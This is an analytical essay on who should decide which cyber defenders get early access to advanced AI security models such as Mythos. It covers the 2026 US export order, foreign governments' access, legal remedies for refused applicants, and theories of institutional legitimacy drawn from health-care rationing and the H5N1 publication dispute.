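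The location of a partner's headquarters is a poor guide to which countries benefit. Anthropic pointed out that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries, and a Microsoft patch protects clinics in Kenya as well as in the United States. But an American partner has little reason to scan software that Kenya's government or banks wrote for themselves.

Anthropic's estimate that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people also suggests a preference that works against small countries. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so even an attack that shut down every public service there would affect far fewer people.

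### What the June order did to defenders abroad

The June 12 export order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. It also covered foreign staff at US companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some international companies began to restrict use of Anthropic's models by location. JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its Hong Kong staff, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

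Some participants kept the older Mythos Preview, Constantin reported, but many foreign defenders did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately after the controls ended on June 30. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that India was still waiting in early July because only the original Glasswing participants could use Mythos 5. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun restoring the model to organizations abroad.

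### What other governments asked for and got

Japan was the most successful at getting access. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about access in May, and he said it would come in about two weeks. The Japanese government and some banks got it in the third week, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Katayama had argued that finance is among the first industries at risk because it depends on cross-border transactions, many of them instant transactions between Japan and the United States. She declined to name the banks because their contracts were with a private company, "even if the government is taking a leading role".

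British banks waited much longer. On April 16 Anthropic expected to bring them Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks later they still had no access. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) quoted Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as saying that Anthropic was willing but that access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". In mid-July the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the UK arms of American lenders, according to Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

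Bailey's and Katayama's remarks are good evidence that the US government influenced foreign access before the June order, although both were describing American decisions from outside.

OpenAI offered the British banks an alternative, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Lloyds and Nationwide were among those that got it, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model performed about as well as Mythos in simulated tasks. OpenAI made the same offer to financial organizations in the EU, Japan and Canada, so Anthropic's delays probably did less harm to large banks in those places than one would think from the headlines. But OpenAI is also an American company, and the US government could restrict both developers at once.

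The European Union wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access to Mythos, and Anthropic offered it in early June, but the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The export order interrupted the talks for 18 days, which explains only part of the delay before ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

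India is Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, but Indian organizations didn't get quick or wide access. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, asked to join Glasswing. After the June expansion, fewer than 10 Indian organizations had access, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer Gupta quoted, wanted India to ask for the same treatment as US allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, wanted transparent eligibility tiers and feared that case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining chip.

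Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partner countries to help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", as quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

NATO got access to Mythos in June and to OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity AI in November. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise.

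Japan's success probably owed a lot to its close relationship with the US Treasury. A country whose finance minister rarely meets the Treasury secretary could not easily have done the same, even if its hospitals had very weak defenses.

### Who can speak for defenders abroad?

The US government can restrict access to American models anywhere in the world, but hospital patients in Kenya and Britain can't vote it out of office. It does have selfish reasons to include foreign defenders. American banks exchange payments with foreign ones and rely on some of the same suppliers. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in July, Bailey (2026) accepted that some restriction is an important part of managing the risks, but warned that those risks would cross borders. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Stargardter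 in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. These are good reasons for the US government to include foreign defenders, but the decision is still its own.

Other governments can vouch for defenders in their own countries, as India's could for an Indian bank, but they may put state agencies and favored companies first. Some defenders have no government they can ask. An exiled newspaper, for example, may need protection from the same government that would have to nominate it.

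Most governments also can't force an American developer to give their defenders access. The EU has more leverage than most, because its AI Act lets regulators examine the riskiest general-purpose models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use its new enforcement powers to get access to Mythos if needed. But regulators would be examining the model for safety, not using it to defend networks, so the Commission could get access and European hospitals could still be left out of Glasswing.

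A developer could ignore nationality, and Anthropic has said it wants to reach many more countries. But defenders abroad didn't choose Anthropic either, so its choice of defenders would be no more representative. They may also doubt its neutrality. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against US adversaries, according to Chatham House, and OpenAI is working with a military alliance. There may be good reasons for both projects, but a water utility in a country outside the alliance can fairly ask whether its safety matters to either company.

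### Could an international body choose?

In June, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* described it as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

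The G7 does not appear to have set up the scheme. Axios reported that when the US government finished its own framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. Even if the G7 scheme succeeded, seven governments would be choosing for the rest of the world. Chatham House expected the scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

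The United Nations would be more representative but even less likely to succeed. Chatham House considered global rules a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies, and the Trump administration prefers deals with one country at a time. Russia and China would also expect a vote, but the US government accuses both of sponsoring the kind of attacks early access is meant to stop. Applicants would hesitate to describe their weaknesses to a committee that included either country.

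Financial regulators already cooperate more closely. The Bank of England and the US Treasury jointly chair a G7 group on cybersecurity, which could nominate banks for early access. But the group has no expertise in choosing between a bank and a water utility. Bailey (2026), in *Growth and regulation*, made the more modest request that countries coordinate the testing that models go through before wide release.

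COVAX, the international program for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, shows how much an allocator depends on its suppliers. It had a published formula for allocating doses, based mainly on population, but rich countries had bought much of the supply in advance. In March 2021, India also halted most exports from one of COVAX's main manufacturers. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. An international body that allocated early access to AI models would depend on a few developers, mostly in the United States, and the US Commerce Department could still withdraw access to their models.

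A regional body with a secure place to run the models might be easier to set up. Techzine reported that the European Commission and ENISA are drafting a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they hope to finish by the end of 2026. If the developers and the US government agreed, ENISA could use such a platform to scan software for hospitals in all 27 EU countries without giving each one a model. Poorer regions would need money and staff to set up something similar, and a developer that wanted to reach them could start by covering those costs.

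## What an excluded applicant can do

A rejected applicant can complain to the developer, sue it, or sue the US government. Some applicants would have a respectable case, but none of these routes is likely to get anyone access before the head start ends.

### Complaining to the developer

A refused applicant normally has no contract for early access, so the developer hasn't broken any promise to it. An organization that loses access after admission does have a contract, but Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion under its rules. California courts, which are the most likely to interpret a San Francisco company's terms, read a duty of good faith into every contract but rarely let that duty override a right the contract states plainly.

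Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to let applicants appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision. Applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, which helps if they forgot a document but not if Anthropic distrusts their country.

Individuals may have more protection than companies. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or national origin against people in the state. A foreign maintainer living in Oakland could sue a developer that refused them because of their citizenship, although the developer would have a good defense if export controls required the refusal. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and request human review. A maintainer who failed an automated identity check could try this, but it is unclear whether being denied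 access to a model is significant enough.

### Using competition law

The hypothetical security vendor that competes with an existing partner has the most to gain from competition law. US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exceptions are refusals that help a company get or keep a monopoly, and refusals that competitors agree on. Anthropic has strong rivals in OpenAI and Google, so the vendor would struggle to prove a monopoly and would do better to look for evidence of an agreement among competitors.

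The most helpful precedent is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a news agency jointly owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, and it supplied only its members. If a member objected to admitting a competitor from its own city, the competitor had to win a majority vote of the members and pay a large fee. The Supreme Court struck down these rules, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still set conditions for membership, but it could no longer count competition with an existing member against an applicant.

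*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is less encouraging. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without warning, hearing or explanation. The Supreme Court ruled that unfair procedure alone didn't violate antitrust law. Courts could treat such an expulsion as automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or sole control of something retailers needed to compete. Otherwise, they had to weigh its effects on competition.

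An unexplained refusal by Anthropic therefore does not by itself give a vendor an antitrust claim. The vendor would need evidence that rivals such as CrowdStrike had helped to keep it out, and nothing public suggests that they did. It would also have to allege facts that made an agreement to exclude it plausible before a court would let it demand Anthropic's internal emails. Both precedents are a bigger threat to a shared body whose members vote on applicants than to Anthropic, especially because defendants who lose a federal antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused.

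EU law may be slightly more helpful. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, though it is hard to say whether anyone dominates a market this new. Traditionally, a company refused by a dominant supplier had to show that it couldn't do without the product. In February 2025 the EU's top court relaxed that test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had turned away an Italian energy company's app for charging electric cars. The court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing a company access can be illegal even if that company could survive without the platform.

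A European vendor could argue that Anthropic made Mythos into such a platform by letting security companies build products on it. But the court also accepted that a real threat to security can justify a refusal, and Anthropic would surely rely on that. The vendor would also need to be prepared for a long dispute, like the one over Android Auto, which began in 2018.

### Suing the US government

An applicant denied early access to a covered frontier model may blame the government, because officials help choose the trusted partners. Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409 bars lawsuits over breaches of the order itself, but it leaves other laws intact. These include the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge an agency's final decision as unlawful or unreasonable.

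A defender left off a list of trusted partners may have no final government decision to challenge. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, no agency published an order, and a White House official maintained that the companies decide for themselves. An excluded defender would have to persuade a judge that a private conversation amounted to a final decision with legal effects, while OpenAI and the government could each blame the other. Just Security expected courts to block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a statute, but a judge would have much less to strike down in a voluntary arrangement.

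A Supreme Court decision from August 2026 also suggests that a lawsuit over the AI order could fail. The court voted six to three to dismiss a lawsuit by several states over presidential directives on mail-in ballots. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the states had no right to sue because the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch". Section 3 of the AI order likewise only instructs officials to design a voluntary system. However, a defender that officials had refused could point to a more concrete harm than the states could.

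Export controls produce a formal order, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on court review. An excluded applicant can still challenge an order in court, mainly by claiming that it violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted.

The June order looked vulnerable to the claim that it exceeded those powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was a confidential letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a license. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. It also treated use of a model as a "release" of technology, although a user who reads the model's answers never sees its code or its weights, the numbers set during training. The Commerce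 Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of answers.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. The government ended the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No court ruled on the order, which shows that the government can cut off a company for weeks and lift the restriction before a judge rules on it.

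Legion already had access to lose. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company, which President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms on security grounds, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. That right protects property a company already has, so it might help a defender whose access the government cut off, but probably not a new applicant. The small testing firm abroad has an even weaker claim, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory generally have no constitutional rights.

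### When officials put pressure on a company

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA and other gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment, because officials can't coerce a company into punishing someone's speech for them. An advocacy group could use the same argument if an official threatened OpenAI to make it drop the group for criticizing the president.

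Most refused applicants couldn't use it, because officials who pass over a rural hospital for its size, or a testing firm for its country, aren't punishing it for its speech. Even the advocacy group would have to prove that the official had threatened the developer rather than just asked for a favor. OpenAI may have felt threatened when it limited GPT-5.6, but nobody has published evidence of an explicit threat.

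The advocacy group would also have to show that the pressure caused its exclusion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected complaints about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't tie the pressure closely enough to the removal of their posts. This was partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing such material. AI developers also have their own reasons for refusing applicants. Few refused defenders will have evidence as good as Anthropic had in its California retaliation case, which it won after President Trump had attacked the company publicly.

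### How secrecy blocks a challenge

An applicant needs to know what officials required and whom they admitted to show that they treated it unfairly. DarkMatter could appeal to Mozilla on six specific grounds because Mozilla had given its reasons in public. By contrast, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported in July that the procedures, standards and definitions for the US framework were unpublished.

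Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They also warned that sharing it with only the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's August briefings had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The letter does not mention trusted partners, so a refused defender might still get no explanation even if the government published everything the letter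 asked for.

The White House does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, but it made its position clear in a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also sought the documents that identify the trusted partners. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported. One of them is the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

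The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged material such as internal advice. The classification claim is surprising. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a White House official who implied in August that the framework was unclassified but said officials wouldn't "broadcast" it. The executive order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Parts of the framework may well be sensitive, but it is hard to believe that seven pages contain nothing safe to publish. A judge can read the records privately and decide whether the government has withheld too much.

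### Proposals for reform

The most relevant proposal for refused defenders is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. An open-source maintainer could at least argue that their work met such criteria.

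The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It wants federally funded research centers, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models independently, while federal agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The assessors would check judgments about models, so a refused applicant couldn't take its complaint to them.

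Besides mandatory disclosure, the Center for American Progress wants guaranteed access to the courts when the government restricts a model, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the restriction. Guaranteed court review would fill the biggest gap in export-control law. Congress would find it hard to overrule a restriction because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has had to pass a new law to cancel an executive decision, and the president could veto that law.

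The think tank described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Neither appears to have become law by early December. A law on restricting models would help excluded defenders only if it covered who gets early access.

For now, the administration prefers self-regulation. The safety pact that AI companies signed with Trump in September is only "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A refused applicant couldn't enforce such a pact in court.

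Each type of reform has costs for security and speed:

| Reform | Security objection | Speed objection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Attackers could tailor their applications | Officials would have to update them as models change | Developers publish some; the US government publishes none for trusted partners |
| Written reasons | They could expose an intelligence source | Each refusal would take longer | No known guarantee from any selecting body |
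| Time limits | Hurried reviewers could admit an attacker | Reviewers could refuse hard cases to save time | Anthropic has targets for two of its three tiers |
| Independent appeal | More people would see secret evidence | It could outlast the head start | None known |
| Reports to Congress | Names could leak | They would arrive after the decisions | Executive Order 14409 requires none |
| Court review of government restrictions | Judges could misjudge a threat | Cases can take years | Possible now, but very limited for export controls |

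The objections to publishing criteria are the weakest, because Anthropic already publishes detailed requirements and has kept changing its program. Written reasons can be short. An honest applicant told "We could not confirm who owns your company" would know what to fix without learning how the selecting body checks ownership.

Time limits on reviews need a rule for overdue applications. It would be safer to send these to a senior reviewer and publish how many there are than to admit or refuse them automatically. Automatic admission would let attackers in whenever reviewers were busy, and automatic refusal would punish applicants for a delay they didn't cause.

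An independent appeal is the hardest to design, because a refusal may be based on secret information from a spy. Britain has a similar problem in some immigration cases, so it appoints special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. They generally can't discuss that evidence with the person, who may have an innocent explanation. A selecting body could similarly use a small panel of cleared reviewers. The panel couldn't hear every case if hundreds of thousands of defenders applied, so it could start with operators of essential services and companies whose direct rivals already have access. While an applicant waited, the developer could scan the applicant's code and send them the results.

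## What would make a selecting body legitimate

An appeal can correct a mistaken refusal, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic or the White House decide who gets early access.

Anthropic has the power to decide because it controls the model. Many organizations also accept its decisions, since they lobbied for access and signed its terms. Neither fact gives it the right to decide. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) draws this distinction for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right.

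Glasswing's partners have a self-interested reason to accept a process that admitted them, so it is more revealing to ask what a refused applicant owes the selecting body. If the body has the right to decide, a refused testing firm has some reason to respect the decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. The firm can complain and push for reform, but it shouldn't borrow an admitted firm's login. If the body has no such right, the firm may still have good reasons not to borrow the login, such as the risk that someone steals it, but the refusal itself isn't one of them.

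Acceptance still matters in practice, because a selecting body needs maintainers, banks and governments to cooperate with it. In *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, Bernstein (2011) argues that the standards an institution must meet depend partly on the communities that have to accept its authority. Deciding which communities count is difficult, because Glasswing's members might be content with a system that ignores everyone else.

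### Where the right could come from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote in *Governing in Europe* (1999) that a decision can be democratically legitimate because it reflects what the people want or because it solves their common problems well. The US government can appeal to the first source of legitimacy, but Anthropic has to rely on the second, for which it can point to the more than 100,000 flaws its partners have found.

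Elections are a very imprecise way to authorize a choice of defenders. Staszewski, a legal scholar, argues that elections do not hold officials accountable for specific policy decisions and never will. An American who dislikes how officials handled the GPT-5.6 customers has to use the same vote to judge them on taxes, wars and everything else. Even an elected president can pick one hospital over another on a whim. In *Beyond Accountability*, Bressman criticizes the idea that presidential control is enough to make agencies legitimate, because it overlooks the danger of arbitrary decisions.

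Good results alone don't give a body the right to choose which defenders get early access. A neighbor who breaks into a house and fixes a leaking pipe has done some good, but hasn't earned the right to choose the next repair. People also disagree about what counts as a good result when one choice protects a bank and another protects a hospital.

Expertise has been a popular justification for authority since Plato's *Republic*, which compares ruling a city to navigating a ship. The philosopher David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them. Choosing who gets early access also requires several kinds of expertise, and no institution has all of them. Even perfect knowledge of software could not settle the value judgments involved, such as whether a hospital's patients matter more than a bank's customers.

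A selecting body could be legitimate because the people it affects have agreed to let it decide. John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) bases government on this kind of consent. But agreement means little when people can't realistically refuse. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democratic country can hardly stay out of the WTO, so its membership isn't fully voluntary. A water utility that accepts Anthropic's terms because it has no comparable tool is in a similar position, and its customers, who would suffer from an attack, haven't agreed to those terms.

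### A standard for institutions that no electorate controls

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, describes the problem they were trying to solve. International institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it, and the consent of states can't fill the gap. Buchanan and Keohane therefore combined several tests:

- Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. This is normally necessary but not enough, partly because democracies tend to neglect foreigners.
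- The institution must not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people couldn't get without it. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better.
- It must broadly follow its own procedures and pursue the goals it claims to have.
- It must give outsiders enough information to check all this, and let them challenge the terms on which it answers to anyone.

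The last test is the most useful for early access. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. Anthropic likewise answers to its investors and, increasingly, to the US government, but neither represents other defenders, such as a hospital in Kenya.

They also argue that outsiders can reasonably be suspicious of secrecy, just as a buyer should suspect a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. By this reasoning, outsiders have grounds to suspect the White House because it refuses to release any of its framework records, and Anthropic because it doesn't say how many applicants it refuses. The inference is weaker in security than in trade, because a selecting body can have honest reasons to keep secrets.

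The main weakness of this standard is that its tests have no set weights. An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more tests it passes, but in extraordinary circumstances it may fail one or two and still be legitimate, which gives its defenders a lot of room to excuse its failures. The standard is also meant for institutions that states create, so the first test doesn't fit a company very well. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that have neither a strong government nor a real democratic public, and early access has a similar problem on a global scale.

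### What rationing health care can teach

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. American health insurers were deciding which treatments to pay for, without a public mandate and often without explaining their decisions. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an insurer should fund a costly drug that gives a few patients a small chance of survival or a cheap treatment that helps thousands a little.

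Daniels and Sabin proposed judging the process instead of insisting on one correct answer, a solution they later revisited in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008). *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, which applies the idea to intensive care, quotes Daniels's argument that "in the absence of consensus on distribution principles, we need a fair process".

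*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the four conditions for a fair process. Each has a fairly direct equivalent in early access:

- Public reasons: anyone can find out what the institution decided and why. If Anthropic put banks ahead of hospitals, it would have to publish its reason.
- Relevant reasons: the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. The number of people an attack could hurt is relevant, but how much an applicant spends on Claude isn't.
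- A route of appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in response to new arguments. A volunteer maintainer could show that a usage ranking had missed copies of their library inside medical devices.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions. An outside auditor with access to the files could do this for a developer.

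This approach suits early access because places are scarce and people will probably never agree on how to rank defenders. It requires a selecting body to choose openly and for defensible reasons, which a private company can do. Insurers are also a closer comparison than most public bodies because, like such a company, they earn money from the people whose requests they judge.

But the comparison with medicine isn't perfect, because giving early access to the wrong organization could endanger others, while giving a patient the wrong drug doesn't endanger other patients. Publishing the reasons for refusing access could also help criminals, which is rarely a risk when a treatment is refused, so a selecting body would have to publish some reasons only in general terms.

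Critics object that the conditions leave too much undecided. *The ethical canary*, a 2024 paper, reports complaints that nobody can say precisely which reasons are relevant, and that people disagree about fair procedures just as they do about fair outcomes. One fair-minded person might put a bank first because its failure would spread to other banks, while another might prefer a rural hospital because it has fewer ways to protect itself. Both reasons are relevant, so the framework provides no way to choose between them. It is much more useful for ruling out bad reasons, such as an applicant's politics or its rivalry with an existing partner, which are behind most accusations of favoritism.

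### The dispute over two bird-flu papers

In 2011, scientists and governments faced a similar choice about whether to give dangerous information only to people who could use it for defense. H5N1, a bird-flu virus, rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. The teams' methods could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in nature, but also help someone start a pandemic.

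In December 2011 the US government accepted advice from an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The journals *Science* and *Nature* would publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the H5N1 flu experiments, and the government would create a secure system for giving those details to people with a legitimate need. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider leaving out details only if there was a way to share them with the relevant flu researchers and health officials. The plan therefore depended on someone choosing the recipients.

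Nobody worked out how to do that. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva, where they discussed what criteria recipients should meet, which organization should govern access, and whether laboratories around the world could keep the details secret. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. They also doubted that it would work, because the methods weren't new and a knowledgeable scientist could guess the missing parts. The WHO's report is reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

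The legal problems were serious too. Countries had agreed in 2011 to share flu samples in return for a share of the benefits, and some might have stopped sending them if the United States had restricted the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that research can lose its exemption from US export controls if the government requires a security review before publication. Scientists might then need a license to discuss their work with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory. It was also unclear what penalty would stop a recipient from sharing the details.

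In March 2012 the government told the NSABB that it still hadn't found a suitable system, and the board then reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The board changed its advice partly because there was no system, and partly because both scientists had clarified their results and the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's still would.

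Both studies came out in full that May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The board kept asking for a system of controlled access, but in November it reported that the only choices were still open publication or severe restriction. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider limiting papers to selected recipients in future, while *Science*'s editors supported creating an international system. The US government turned to reviewing risky experiments earlier, at the funding stage.

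Some of the people who gave advice also had conflicts of interest. The WHO meeting included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They knew the work better than almost anyone, but they had an interest in publishing it. Experts also disagreed about the risks. After its split vote, the NSABB admitted that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

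AI developers have solved the hardest practical problem from 2012 because they can cut off anyone who misuses a model, whereas nobody can make a scientist forget a method. But this control doesn't answer the Geneva group's question about who should govern access. The flu scientists had to face that question before restricting their findings because they needed journals and governments to cooperate, while Anthropic could start restricting access without answering it.

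### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five simpler tests to each candidate.

| Selecting body | Democratic authorization | Good results | Fair procedure | Expertise | Consent of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | None: voters didn't choose them and can't remove them. | Promising: partners found many flaws, but nobody has compared them with excluded organizations. | Partial: they publish many requirements but offer no independent appeal. | Partial: they know their models well, but not which small suppliers matter most. | Weak: participants accept the terms, but people who rely on excluded defenders have no say. |
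| US executive | Partial: Americans elect the president, but foreigners don't and the choices are mostly secret. | Unknown: officials haven't released a list of trusted partners. | Poor: they have published no criteria for trusted partners. | Partial: intelligence agencies know about attackers, but officials have little experience of choosing defenders. | Weak: developers cooperated under pressure, and most defenders had no say. |
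| Clearinghouses | Mixed: Gold Eagle answers to elected officials, but an industry body answers to its members. | Unknown: none is known to have chosen who gets a model. | Uncertain: independent staff could be fair, but voting members could block rivals. | Potentially strong: members could combine knowledge of models, attackers and industries. | Partial: members join voluntarily, but many small operators and maintainers wouldn't belong. |
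| National CERTs | Partial: they have a public mandate, but only in their own countries and not for this job. | Unknown: none is known to have done it. | Mixed: outsiders can question a civilian agency more easily than one inside an intelligence service. | Partial: they know local defenders, but several got the models late. | Partial: many defenders already work with them, but never agreed to let them ration access. |
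| Published rules | Depends on the author: a legislature could adopt them, but companies write the current ones. | Partial: they can admit thousands, but don't show who should go first. | Potentially strong: applicants know the requirements in advance, unless someone keeps hidden discretion. | Depends on the author: rules are only as good as the knowledge behind them. | Possible: defenders could comment on a draft before it took effect. |

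Clearinghouses and published rules do well in the table partly because nobody has fully tried them. The table is a bit unfair because it compares their potential with the actual records of Anthropic and the White House. Gold Eagle might look worse after six months of choosing which banks get early access.

### How long does urgency excuse a provisional selecting body?

Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution that fails some of their tests might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. Anthropic had a good case for this exception in April, when no public body was ready to choose the defenders and the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

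Urgency is a much weaker excuse in December. Anthropic has published detailed rules, but it still has no independent appeal and has set no date for handing anything over. The government can't use urgency to justify keeping its criteria secret either, since it finished its framework in August.

The bird-flu dispute shows that temporary measures can outlast their deadlines. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their riskiest experiments, and it lasted about a year even though the delay inconvenienced the researchers themselves. A selecting body that benefits from its position has even less reason to give up its role on time.

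The provisional period has to be much shorter than the head start, though no theory of legitimacy gives an exact deadline. If other developers catch up as soon as Anthropic expects, a provisional body that lasted a year could make every important decision before anyone replaced it. Three months is probably enough to publish criteria and appoint an outside reviewer, though not to set up an international institution.

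A new model shouldn't justify another rushed selection, because developers know that more capable models are coming and can prepare a fair process in advance. Provisional choices should also expire unless someone reviews them. Otherwise hurried choices become lasting advantages, as they did for the existing Glasswing members in October.

### Does anyone qualify?

A skeptic could argue that no existing institution has the right to choose which defenders get early access. A flaw in common software can hurt people in every country, so the choice of who looks for it first affects people everywhere. No institution has a mandate from all of them, and a committee of institutions wouldn't either, because none of its members has the right to decide for, say, a hospital in Kenya. Published rules have the same problem, since someone has to write them.

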